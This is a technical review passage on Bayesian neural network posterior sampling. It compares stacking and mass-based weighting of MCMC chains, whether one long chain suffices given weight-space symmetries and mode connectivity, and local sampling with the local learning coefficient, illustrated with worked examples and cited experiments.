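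Bayesian deep ensembles normally weight every chain equally, so a mode's influence depends on how many training runs end up there, not on how much posterior probability it holds.

Bayesian inference weights each mode by its posterior mass, but an ordinary chain doesn't provide that mass and sequential Monte Carlo estimates it only noisily. Also, if seven chains sample the same mode and each receives the mode's full mass, that mode is counted seven times. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend grouping chains that cover the same region when there are many chains.

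An easier substitute, pseudo-Bayesian model averaging, scores each chain by how well it predicts observations left out of the fit. Let $p_k(y_i \mid y_{-i})$ be the density that chain $k$ gives to observation $i$ when that observation is left out. The weights are

$$w_k \propto \exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_k(y_i \mid y_{-i})\right).$$

This rule tends to give almost all the weight to one chain. If one chain's average score is 0.01 better than another's, then with 1,000 observations the ratio of their weights is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to one.

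Stacking uses the same leave-one-out densities but chooses all the weights together, to make the combined prediction as good as possible. With $q_{ik}$ as shorthand for the density that chain $k$ gives to the left-out observation $i$, it solves

$$\max_{w}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(w_1 q_{i1} + w_2 q_{i2} + \dots + w_K q_{iK}\right),$$

where no weight can be negative and the weights must add up to 1.

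Because the weighted sum is inside the logarithm, a chain can receive weight by predicting observations that the others predict badly, even if its average score is lower. Adding a duplicate of an existing chain doesn't improve the best combined prediction, so stacking is insensitive to how many chains end up in each mode. Yao and colleagues add a weak penalty that favours an even split when two chains predict equally well.

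Computing the leave-one-out densities exactly would mean running every chain again for each observation. It could also be ambiguous, because removing an observation might send a chain to a different mode. Yao and colleagues avoid both problems by reweighting the samples they already have. Dividing the chain's distribution by the likelihood of observation $i$ removes that observation's influence:

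$$p_k(\theta \mid y_{-i}) \propto \frac{p_k(\theta \mid y)}{p(y_i \mid \theta)}.$$

Each sample $\theta_{ks}$ therefore gets an importance weight $r_{iks} = 1/p(y_i \mid \theta_{ks})$, and

$$p_k(y_i \mid y_{-i}) \approx \frac{\sum_s r_{iks}\, p(y_i \mid \theta_{ks})}{\sum_s r_{iks}}.$$

With these raw weights, every term in the numerator is 1, and the estimate is the harmonic mean of the likelihoods. Suppose an observation has densities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under three samples. Their ordinary average is 0.33, but the leave-one-out estimate is $3/(2 + 2.5 + 10)$, or 0.21. The third sample dominates the estimate, and would do so almost completely if its density were 0.001. To limit this effect, Yao and colleagues fit a smooth curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the largest weights and replace them with values from the curve. The fit also helps detect when the estimate is unreliable.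 The calculation takes very little time compared with sampling.

### When the exact posterior predicts worse

A model with one parameter shows how far stacking can depart from the posterior. Yao and colleagues drew 100 observations from an equal mixture of two Cauchy distributions, which are bell-shaped but have very heavy tails:

$$y_i \sim \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Cauchy}(-10, 1) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Cauchy}(10, 1).$$

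They then fitted a model with a single centre, $y_i \sim \mathrm{Cauchy}(\mu, 1)$, and a flat prior on $\mu$. The model is wrong because no single value of $\mu$ can produce both groups of observations. The posterior has two peaks, near $-9.8$ and $9.8$.

In this example the posterior placed all but about one part in a million of its mass on the right-hand peak. A small imbalance in the data is enough to cause this. On geometric average, each observation from the right-hand group multiplies the odds in favour of the right-hand peak by about 98, and each one from the left-hand group divides them by the same factor. If 52 observations come from the right and 48 from the left, the four extra observations raise the odds to about $98^4$, or 92 million to one. More data won't usually restore the balance, since even a slight surplus on one side puts nearly all the mass on that side's peak.

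Stacking gave the right-hand peak a weight of 0.52. With the observations split 52 to 48, the objective is approximately $52 \log w + 48 \log(1 - w)$ plus a constant, where $w$ is the weight of the right-hand peak, and it is maximized at $w = 0.52$. A weight close to 1 would score very poorly, because the combined prediction would give almost no density to 48 of the observations.

With a large sample, the expected log predictive density is −4.83 for the exact posterior and −3.14 for an equal mixture of the two peaks, so a typical new observation receives about 5.4 times as much density from the mixture. The posterior does badly because it is computed as if a single value of $\mu$ produced all the data. As the data accumulate, it settles on one value, even when none is right. Stacking finds the combination of values that predicts best, and by mixing two versions of the wrong model it can recover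 the true distribution almost exactly. If the model were right, the posterior would settle on the true value and this advantage would disappear.

The result is not a Bayesian posterior, because the weights measure usefulness for prediction instead of probability given the data. This difference doesn't vanish with more data. In the example, the posterior's odds become more extreme while the stacking weights approach one half. The disagreement between the two peaks reflects two real groups in the data, and further observations would only confirm them. The usual split of entropy would still count this disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, which more data should reduce. That may not matter to someone who wants good predictions, but it could mislead someone deciding whether to collect more data.

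Yao and colleagues also tested stacking on a small neural network with 40 hidden units, trained on 1,000 images to distinguish handwritten ones from twos. They ran 50 NUTS chains from random starting weights. When the starting weights ranged from $-50$ to $50$, many chains performed poorly and worsened the equally weighted average, but stacking gave them little weight. Weighting by estimated posterior mass and pseudo-Bayesian averaging each put nearly all the weight on one chain, sometimes the wrong one. Stacked chains of 1,500 iterations did better than the best single chain after 4,000. The Pareto diagnostic indicated that the leave-one-out estimates were inaccurate, but stacking still beat the other weightings.

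When the starting weights lay between $-0.001$ and $0.001$, all 50 chains were practically identical, and reweighting made no difference. This range was also the most efficient setting. Bayesian deep ensembles start from trained networks, so they should contain few very poor chains, and weighting the chains equally may do little harm to their predictions. Yao and colleagues left larger, modern networks to future work. Sommer and Rügamer still list better weighting of samples as a way to improve predictions and calibration.

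## The case that one long chain is enough

The weighting of separate chains matters only if their predictions differ, and some evidence suggests that the predictions of long chains on large networks mostly agree. On this view, the posterior has an enormous number of modes, but most are copies of one another, and regions of high density connect many of the rest. A long enough chain can therefore sample nearly the full range of predictions by itself.

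### Counting the copies

Two hidden units can swap places without changing the predictions, because the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. Fifty units can be arranged in 50! ways. Units that use the tanh function add a further symmetry, because $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$. Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights has no effect on the output, and each of the 50 units allows this independently. One layer of 50 tanh units therefore gives

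$$50! \times 2^{50} \approx 3 \times 10^{79}$$

equivalent settings. In deeper networks the counts for the layers multiply.

These copies have the same likelihood because they make the same predictions. They also have the same prior density if the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with equal variance for every weight, so each copy of a mode holds the same share of the posterior. Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*, use this to shrink the sampling problem. They divide weight space into $C$ regions, where $C$ is the number of copies, so that each region contains one version of every function the network can represent. Apart from a negligible set of boundary cases, the Bayesian model average is then

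$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx C \int_{S} p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw,$$

where $S$ is any one of the regions. A sampler that covers one region properly has covered all the predictions. It doesn't even have to stay inside that region, because samples scattered across many copies give the same average.

The result excludes ReLU units. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, so infinitely many settings are equivalent. A Gaussian prior also gives these rescaled settings different densities.

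Wiese and colleagues checked how many modes remain after removing equivalent copies. They sampled a network with three tanh units, which has 48 copies of each parameter setting, then flipped signs and relabelled units until each unit played the same role in every sample. A single mode remained on one synthetic dataset, and three modes with different predictions remained on another. Wiese and colleagues attribute the three modes to the network's limited capacity. If so, larger networks may have fewer such modes, but the experiment doesn't test this.

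### How many chains the remaining modes need

Suppose three modes with different predictions remain, and a new chain lands in mode $i$ with probability $\pi_i$. Finding them all is like collecting a full set of picture cards, where most of the waiting is for the rarest card. If $G$ is the number of chains needed, its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \sum_i \frac{1}{\pi_i} - \sum_{i<j} \frac{1}{\pi_i + \pi_j} + 1,$$

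and the bound that Wiese and colleagues derive is

$$P(G < \rho) \ge 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[G]}{\rho}.$$

The example from Wiese and colleagues uses probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Finding all three modes then takes about 13 chains on average, and the bound requires about 1,316 for a 99% chance of finding them all. They give 1,274, perhaps because they rounded the probabilities. The bound is very loose because it uses only the average of $G$. By direct calculation, 56 chains are enough for the same 99% chance.

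Both numbers depend on the landing probabilities, which nobody knows in advance, but not on the size of the network or on how many copies each mode has. If only one chain in a thousand landed in the rarest mode, a 99% chance of finding it would take about 4,600 chains. Wiese and colleagues think a small number of distinct modes is plausible because methods that look at only a few places, such as deep ensembles, predict well. This is indirect evidence, since a method can predict well on most inputs and still miss modes.

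They conclude that many short chains are a better use of computation than one long chain, but their results are less clear. They compared one sample from each of 1,274 chains with 1,274 samples from one chain. The table shows the log predictive density and its standard error for a network with three hidden layers of 16 tanh units.

| Dataset | 1,274 chains | One chain |
|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 0.72 ± 0.10 |
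| Concrete | 0.26 ± 0.07 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Diabetes | −1.18 ± 0.08 | −1.22 ± 0.09 |
| Energy | 2.07 ± 0.46 | 2.38 ± 0.11 |
| Forest fires | −1.43 ± 0.45 | −1.69 ± 0.49 |
| Yacht | 3.31 ± 0.21 | 0.15 ± 0.09 |

On four of these six datasets, the difference is within the error margins, and on three further synthetic datasets the two methods tied to two decimal places. This is a strong result for the single chain, because it drew the same number of samples with far less computation. The 1,274 chains each had a warm-up of 1,024 iterations, or about 1.3 million altogether, while a single chain with the same warm-up needs about 2,300 iterations in total. On the yacht data, however, the single chain did far worse, and without other chains for comparison, its user might not have noticed.

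### Paths between modes

For one chain to be enough, the sampler must also be able to travel between modes that are not copies of each other. Research on mode connectivity suggests that such routes often exist. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights of two trained networks. They are linearly connected if the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) stays low at every point on the line segment $(1-t)w_1 + t w_2$ between them. They have a curved connection if the loss stays low along some continuous path between them, even if that path bends.

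Test error is usually high somewhere along the straight line between the weights of two independently trained networks. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) measured this error for pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10. For VGG-16, it reached 90% at the midpoint, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. For two kinds of residual network, the highest errors along the line were 80% and 66%.

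A single bend was enough to avoid these barriers. The path runs straight from $w_1$ to a bend $\theta$ and then straight to $w_2$. The algorithm holds the two ends fixed and starts the bend at the midpoint. It repeatedly picks a random point on the path, computes the loss there, and moves $\theta$ to reduce it. Training loss and test error were nearly constant along the finished paths. The paths were not unique, since two runs on the same pair of VGG-16 networks, which were 50 units apart, put the bend in places 29.6 units apart.

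The networks' predictions changed along the path. For a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, averaging the predictions from one end with those from a point 40% of the way along gave as low an error as averaging the predictions from both ends. The one-chain view requires this variety within a connected region, since averaging networks that all predicted the same thing would not reduce the error.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found similar paths by a different method at about the same time. They conclude that the paths join the minima into one connected component, with especially low barriers in deep and wide networks. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, found multidimensional regions of low loss that connect many independently trained networks.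 A random sampler can follow a region with some volume much more easily than a thin curve.

Some of the barriers on straight lines between networks exist only because the two networks order their units differently. If unit 7 in one network does the job of unit 12 in the other, the midpoint averages unrelated weights. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed three algorithms that re-order the units of one network to match another. After re-ordering, they found a straight path with no barrier between independently trained residual networks on CIFAR-10. They argue that the loss landscape often has nearly a single basin once re-ordering is allowed, although they report a counterexample. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) relates the number of separate pieces in the set of minima to the symmetries of the loss, under certain conditions.

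Re-ordering hidden units helps the case for one chain because any re-ordered copy of a network's weights gives the same predictions. The chain therefore doesn't have to reach the exact weights that another training run found, and there are so many copies that one of them may be in the basin where the chain already is.

### Why a path may be too narrow

A path of low loss shows that the posterior density can stay high between two modes. But a sampler visits regions in proportion to their probability, which also depends on their width. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a valley in two dimensions. Let $y$ be the position along the valley and $x$ the distance from its floor, with energy

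$$U(x, y) = \tfrac12\, g(y)\, x^2.$$

The floor is perfectly flat, and $g(y)$ determines how steep the walls are. Adding up the probability across the valley at each position gives

$$p(y) \propto \int e^{-g(y)x^2/2}\, dx \propto g(y)^{-1/2}.$$

Di Carlo and colleagues get $1/g(y)$ instead, because their derivation drops a factor of one half, but in both versions a sampler spends less time where the walls are steep.

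In a network, the valley walls can become steeper in many directions at once. If they become $g$ times as steep in $k$ directions, the probability is multiplied by $g^{-k/2}$. For example, if the walls are twice as steep in 100 directions halfway along the path as at its ends, the halfway point is $2^{-50}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-16}$, times as probable as an end. The corresponding figure for the ridge in the one-weight example, with modes at $-5$ and $5$, was $7 \times 10^{-6}$. Crossing a valley with a flat floor could therefore be much harder for a chain than climbing that ridge.

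Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this narrowing in residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. They built paths with the method of Draxler and colleagues and found that the loss stayed low while the walls became steeper towards the middle. They then placed networks partway along a path and trained them with SGD, moving the weights back onto the path every 15 steps. The networks drifted to the nearer end, even though the loss there was slightly higher. Smaller batches and larger learning rates, which make training noisier, sped up the drift.

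This is good evidence that noise can keep a network near the end of a low-loss path, but SGD is not a posterior sampler, and its noise differs from a sampler's in strength and shape. Di Carlo and colleagues also acknowledge that their path-finding methods may favour certain kinds of path. The paths run along the valley floor, while most of a high-dimensional posterior's probability lies well above it, where the valley may have a different shape. Running a chain is an easier way to find out whether it can get through.

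### Three chains and 60 million epochs

Izmailov and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind. They sampled the posterior of a 20-layer residual network on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch HMC, which uses every training image for every gradient. They replaced the ReLU units with a smoother function so that HMC would reject fewer proposals. They ran three chains from different random weights for 290 iterations each and discarded the first 50 of each.

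Izmailov and colleagues used extremely long trajectories. They set the simulated time to about 0.70, which would give an independent draw from a Gaussian as wide as the prior, whose standard deviation was about 0.45. With a step size of $10^{-5}$, each sample took 70,248 steps. The three chains together required about 61 million passes through the data, or epochs. Even on 512 processors, one sample took roughly an hour.

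They computed R-hat for each predicted class probability on the test set and for each weight. On CIFAR-10, about 91% of the predicted probabilities had an R-hat below 1.1. For a different network that classified IMDb film reviews, the figure was 98%. Most weights also had a low R-hat, but some had a very high one, so the chains were sampling different parts of weight space.

With the same amount of computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one. If each chain had been stuck with a narrow set of predictions, a second starting point should have helped more. Izmailov and colleagues reason that a single HMC chain is extremely unlikely to jump between isolated modes. Since their chains still produced varied predictions, they infer that the posterior has connected regions containing very different functions, and that HMC can follow at least some of the paths between those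 functions.

A plot by Izmailov and colleagues supports this reading. It shows the posterior density on the plane through three samples from one chain, each 50 iterations apart. The samples appear on three separate peaks, with low density in between. The chain moved from one to the next, so there must be a path around the low-density regions that lies outside the plane. Counting peaks in a two-dimensional plot can therefore overstate the number of separate modes.

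### How far the result reaches

The chains agreed well but not completely. When Izmailov and colleagues compared one chain with the other two combined, the most likely class was the same for 94.0% of CIFAR-10 test images, but for only 86.0% of images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. A deep ensemble of 50 networks matched the HMC predictions less often, on 91.5% of the ordinary images and 79.3% of the corrupted ones. Some of the disagreement between chains may be sampling noise, since each chain had only 240 samples. The threshold of 1.1 is much looser than the 1.01 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend.

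The result for film reviews is weaker evidence about whether a chain crosses between modes, because the prior strongly shapes that posterior. The network has far more weights than there are reviews, and Izmailov and colleagues found that plots of the posterior density looked virtually identical to plots of the prior. A Gaussian prior has a single peak, so good mixing is less surprising in this case. The likelihood still had some influence, and the samples landed in regions where it was high.

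Three chains are also few, and R-hat can't reveal a region that all of them miss. Adding chains may not reduce this risk if they use the same sampler and draw their starting weights from the same distribution, because they could all miss the same region, such as a narrow mode that is hard to enter but holds a lot of probability. Izmailov and colleagues accept that undiscovered regions could, in principle, contain most of the posterior probability, and say only that they found no evidence of poor mixing in the predictions.

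Chains may mix less well on other networks. In *Connecting the Dots*, Sommer and colleagues found that the predictions of separate chains differed substantially on small regression networks, even when the pooled predictions were well calibrated. They used the no-U-turn sampler on fully connected networks, so their results don't contradict the CIFAR-10 experiment, but they make it risky to generalize from one residual network and one text classifier.

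Chain length also matters. One of the three CIFAR-10 chains took about 20 million epochs, whereas Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary SGLD for 200 epochs on a comparable image task and found that its samples formed a single cluster. Evidence that HMC can explore the posterior in 20 million epochs doesn't show that a chain of practical length can.

Later work by one of the same researchers uses many starts. In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) sampled a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with stochastic-gradient HMC. They took 8 to 16 samples for each posterior and started a separate run from random weights for every sample. Each run in their main comparisons lasted 10,000 epochs, and all the CIFAR-10 experiments together took about 30 million epochs. They say they used separate runs because successive samples from one chain explore a multimodal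 posterior slowly, and because separate runs are easier to spread over many processors. They didn't compare this design with a single long chain, so it reflects a practical judgement and doesn't test the earlier mixing result.

A small experiment in the same paper is more favourable to long chains. Marek and colleagues ran two HMC chains on a two-dimensional classification problem, using a network with five hidden layers of ten units each. R-hat was 1.00 for the predictions and at most 1.05 for the weights. Re-ordering the hidden units alone gives this network about $6 \times 10^{32}$ equivalent copies of each weight setting, so chains stuck near different copies would normally have sampled different weights. But the problem is tiny, and the data may leave most of the weights close to their prior.

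Whether one chain is enough can also depend on temperature. Researchers often sample image classifiers from a "cold" posterior, the posterior raised to the power $1/T$ with $T$ below 1, because it fits the training labels more closely. Cooling makes every barrier higher, the opposite of the flattening in parallel tempering. In the one-weight example, cooling to $T = 0.1$ reduces the density at the midpoint from 7 millionths of the peak to about $5 \times 10^{-52}$. Marek and colleagues plotted the likelihood on a plane through three trained networks and found it spread out at $T = 1$ but tightly concentrated around the three networks when cold. Izmailov and colleagues measured mixing at $T = 1$, so their results are little evidence that one chain can explore a cold posterior.

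## The case for sampling around one trained network

The views so far all aim to cover the posterior, though they disagree about how. In *From Global to Local*, which they have since revised, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) argue instead for sampling around one trained network. They see little theoretical reason to expect stochastic-gradient samplers to cover a network's whole posterior. They also point out that researchers have rarely checked whether these samplers correctly describe even the region around one solution. That region can be hard to sample, because a network's weights can often change in many directions without changing its predictions.

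### A solution that is not a single point

Consider a network with two weights that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. If the correct output is always zero and the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is

$$L(a, b) = (ab)^2.$$

The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross along the two axes. These solutions are degenerate, meaning the loss has no curvature in at least one direction. A Gaussian approximation takes its width from the curvature, so at the point $(1, 0)$ it would be infinitely wide along the axis. At the centre of the cross, the curvature is zero in every direction and no Gaussian fits.

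Larger networks have many sources of degeneracy besides the rescaling of ReLU units. If a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output. If two units have the same incoming weights, the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, is a theory of Bayesian learning that allows for degeneracy. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) built on it in *The Local Learning Coefficient* to measure how degenerate a particular solution is. Let $V(\delta)$ be the volume of weight settings near a solution whose loss is within $\delta$ of the minimum. As $\delta$ shrinks,

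$$V(\delta) \approx c\,\delta^{\lambda}(-\log \delta)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity, and $c$ is a constant. When the loss near a minimum is an ordinary quadratic bowl in $d$ dimensions, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. Degeneracy lowers $\lambda$ because more parameter settings remain nearly optimal as the loss tolerance shrinks.

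The cross has area $2\sqrt{\delta}\,(2 - \log\delta)$ inside the square from $-1$ to $1$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. The bowl $a^2 + b^2$ has $\lambda = 1$. When $\delta$ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the bowl's area shrinks by a factor of 100 and the cross's area by a factor of about 6.

The coefficient also bears on how much weight each mode should get. With $n$ training examples and an average loss of $L_n(w^*)$ at the solution $w^*$, the posterior mass near $w^*$ is roughly proportional to

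$$e^{-nL_n(w^*)}\, n^{-\lambda}.$$

If two modes have the same loss but coefficients of 10 and 11, then with 50,000 examples the first holds about 50,000 times as much probability as the second, ignoring smaller terms. *Patterning* (2026) describes this as a preference for the simpler of two equally good solutions. The formula could in principle supply the mode weights that separate chains lack, but the coefficient estimates would need to be extremely accurate. A 1% error in a coefficient of 1,000 changes the mode's weight by a factor of about $10^{47}$.

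### Holding the chain in place

Exact values of $\lambda$ exist only for special models, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling from

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}.$$

The factor $\beta$ flattens the posterior, as tempering does. The Gaussian term, with strength $\gamma$, pulls the chain back towards the trained network. Staying in one place is usually a sampler's failure, but here it is deliberate. The estimate compares the average loss of $S$ samples with the loss at the solution:

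$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} L_n(w_s) - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

This works because of the volume law. When $m = 1$, the excess loss $\delta$ of a sample has a density proportional to $\delta^{\lambda - 1}e^{-n\beta\delta}$, whose mean is $\lambda/(n\beta)$. Multiplying this mean by $n\beta$ recovers $\lambda$. When $m$ is larger, the estimate converges slowly. For the cross inside its square, with $n\beta = 10{,}000$, perfect sampling would give 0.41 instead of 0.5.

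The choice of $\gamma$ affects the answer. In a direction where the loss has curvature $\mu$, the contribution to the estimate is

$$\frac12 \cdot \frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu + \gamma}.$$

Each steep direction adds one half to the estimate, each flat one adds almost nothing, and $\gamma$ sets the boundary between them. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that the estimate for the same trained model changed steadily with the logarithm of $\gamma$. The estimate's absolute value therefore means little without the sampler's settings.

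The estimate also assumes that $w^*$ is a minimum. Cai (2026) shows in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* that on a plain slope with gradient $g$, the estimate equals $-(n\beta)^2\lVert g\rVert^2/\gamma$, which is negative, although a true coefficient cannot be. Cai instead uses the variance of the sampled losses, which needs no baseline, although a slope still affects it. Small batches add noise to that variance, so Cai evaluates each sample on several batches and subtracts the noise. In one set of experiments on handwritten digits, batch noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance midway through training.

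### Why the convergence proofs do not apply

SGLD approximates continuous motion with discrete steps, and its convergence proofs usually require the gradient of the log density to grow at most linearly with distance. Many assume a global Lipschitz condition, meaning that the gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. In the two-weight example, the gradient along the diagonal $a = b$ grows with the cube of the distance from the centre, so neither condition holds.

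Fast growth can make the sampler itself diverge. Without noise or the Gaussian term, a step from $a = b = r$ leads to

$$r \leftarrow r\,(1 - \epsilon n\beta r^2).$$

If $\epsilon n\beta = 0.1$, a chain at $r = 5$ jumps to $-7.5$, then to about 35, then to about $-4{,}100$. Each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. A smaller step size moves the region where this happens further out but doesn't remove it. A Metropolis-Hastings test would reject such jumps, but SGLD omits it.

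Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the same problem affects deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row. With $N$ layers, the loss is almost surely a polynomial of degree $2N$ in the weights, so the Lipschitz condition can hold only when $N = 1$. Another family of proofs uses a function $V$ with bounded second derivatives that satisfies

$$\lVert\nabla V(w)\rVert^2 + \lVert\nabla\log\pi(w)\rVert^2 \le C\,V(w).$$

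Such a function grows at most quadratically, while the squared gradient of the log density can grow with the power $4N - 2$, so the two growth rates also match only for a single layer. Hutzenthaler and colleagues had already shown in 2011 that the full-data version of the algorithm diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly.

Multiplying weights across layers makes the loss degenerate and also makes its gradient grow too fast to satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Degeneracy alone doesn't violate that condition. For example, the loss $(a + b)^2$ is zero along a whole line, but its gradient grows only linearly and satisfies the Lipschitz condition. The proofs therefore fail because of how the loss behaves far from the solution, and a sampler that stays nearby may still work well.

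A local theory would be a natural replacement, but it is incomplete. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) gives a convergence result within a ball around the minimizers. Its main condition is that the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the excess loss. In the two-weight example, the ratio of the two is $4(a^2 + b^2)$, which falls to zero at the centre of the cross, the most degenerate point, so the condition fails near that point.

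### A benchmark with known answers

Hitchcock and Hoogland have no proof to rely on, so they test samplers on deep linear networks, for which others have worked out $\lambda$ exactly. They compare five algorithms on networks of four sizes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Each chain starts at an optimal setting and runs for 50,000 steps on a million synthetic examples, with batches of 500. They estimate $\lambda$ from only the last tenth of each chain.

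The algorithm that did best overall was SGLD with RMSProp scaling. It keeps a running average $v_i$ of each weight's squared gradient $g_i^2$ and takes smaller steps where gradients are large:

$$v_i \leftarrow b\,v_i + (1-b)\,g_i^2, \qquad \epsilon_i = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{v_i} + \kappa}.$$

Here $b$ sets how slowly the average changes, and $\kappa$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The step size $\epsilon_i$ applies to both the gradient and the noise.

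The relative error, $(\lambda - \hat\lambda)/\lambda$, measures accuracy. Every sampler had an average error of about zero at some step size, but for plain SGLD, a significant fraction of the runs broke down numerically at those step sizes. RMSProp scaling and a similar method based on the Adam optimizer were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. They were also better at ranking networks by their true coefficients, which matters more than absolute accuracy in many applications. Their lead was clear at 10 million parameters, narrower at 100 million and uncertain at 100,000.

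Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp scaling to the Adam version partly because its failures are easier to notice. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump far above $d/2$, the highest possible value of $\lambda$, while the Adam version gets worse gradually. They also found that RMSProp scaling gave more consistent estimates than plain SGLD in a four-layer language model, where the true $\lambda$ is unknown.

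The ranking is less clear on smaller networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. There, Hitchcock and Hoogland could compare the most degenerate optimal settings with less degenerate ones:

| Sampler | Most degenerate settings | Less degenerate settings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGLD | Too low, and variable | Accurate |
| SGLD with RMSProp scaling | Slightly too high | Consistently too high |
| Adam version of SGLD | Slightly too high | Consistently too high |
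| Stochastic-gradient HMC | Accurate, but more variable | Accurate |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC with self-adjusting friction | Accurate, but more variable | Accurate |

The two HMC methods did best across both kinds of setting. Nobody knows whether RMSProp scaling would overestimate the coefficients at less degenerate settings in large networks too, because computing the exact values is infeasible there. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the bias.

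The benchmark is a demanding test of the average loss, but it can miss poor exploration of flat directions. Suppose a chain on the two-weight loss keeps $a$ fixed at 1 and samples only $b$. It still gives the correct coefficient, exactly one half, even though it has covered only one slice of the solution. Such directions can matter for predictions. If one pixel is black in every training image, its weights don't affect the training loss, but they do affect the prediction for a new image where that pixel is bright.

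### Local samples in interpretability

Most users of these methods want to understand how a network works, not how uncertain its predictions are. They often track $\lambda$ during training because changes in it can coincide with changes in what the model does. Lau and colleagues found that training an image classifier with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum led to a lower estimate of $\lambda$ and higher test accuracy. Others sample only the weights of one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, and follow how its role develops.

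Researchers also use local samples to measure susceptibilities, which describe how a component responds to small changes in the data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) tests whether this requires posterior samples by setting $n\beta$ to zero, which leaves only Gaussian noise around the trained weights. The results for the 32 components then become extremely similar, making the components harder to tell apart. This is good evidence that the loss term adds useful information.

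Local samples can also help trace a model's behaviour back to individual training examples. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) compares estimates from these samples with the effect of leaving an example out of training. Its sampler was tuned on deep linear networks with known coefficients, where RMSProp scaling again outperformed plain SGLD.

### Whether the samples stay local

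All of these uses assume that the chain stays near the trained network. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested this with a bracket-matching task on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They defined a region in which the model's predictions stay almost the same, then ran plain SGLD chains, some on the whole model and some on single components. They ran 48 chains for each combination of two step sizes and two temperatures.

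All 192 chains ended outside the region. At the smaller step size, the weights had typically moved by about three times their usual magnitude. Most of the estimates of $\lambda$ were negative, with a median of −172 at the standard temperature. Ji and colleagues explain that the chains were fine-tuning the model on the bracket task. This fits Cai's result for slopes, since a model trained on general text isn't necessarily at a minimum of the bracket loss.

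These chains took only 160 steps and did not use RMSProp scaling, so the experiment doesn't test the benchmark's best sampler. But longer runs alone are unlikely to help. With the standard $\gamma$ of 100, a weight that the loss doesn't constrain has a standard deviation of about 0.04 after 160 steps, which would eventually grow to 0.1. Ji and colleagues calculate that keeping the chains in the region would require a $\gamma$ of about 700,000. At that strength, the Gaussian term dominates the loss, and the samples are no more informative than random noise.

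They instead drew random perturbations, discarded those outside the region and reweighted the rest by their loss. For individual components, the loss inside the region was almost perfectly quadratic. At one intermediate setting, the correction for higher-order terms was typically 0.03% of the estimate. Around these components, the landscape looks more like a bowl with many nearly flat directions than a cross. The curvatures ranged from steep to flat without a gap, so the estimate kept rising with $n\beta$ instead of settling. These results come from one model and one synthetic task, but they suggest that curvature alone may describe much of the region where predictions stay the same.

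### Uncertainty across different solutions

Local samples cannot capture uncertainty across different solutions. In the one-weight example with modes at $-5$ and $5$, a Gaussian term with $\gamma = 1$ centred on the first mode reduces the density at the second by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Even a perfect sampler would almost never visit the second mode, and would understate epistemic uncertainty just as a stuck chain does.

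The samples behind an estimate of $\lambda$ don't give the right uncertainty within a mode either. With a million examples, $\beta = 1/\log n$ corresponds to a temperature of 13.8, which spreads the samples about 3.7 times too widely in steep directions. In flat directions, $\gamma$ rather than the original prior determines the spread. Predictions would require samples drawn at the posterior's own temperature and with its original prior.

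Hitchcock and Hoogland mention one use in prediction, which is to sample around each member of a deep ensemble, as Bayesian deep ensembles do.

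## Whether separate modes make different predictions

Sampling around one network is enough for prediction unless other modes predict differently. Modes that differ only in how their hidden units are labelled make identical predictions, so the test should exclude these copies and compare how much predictions vary within a mode with how much they vary between modes.

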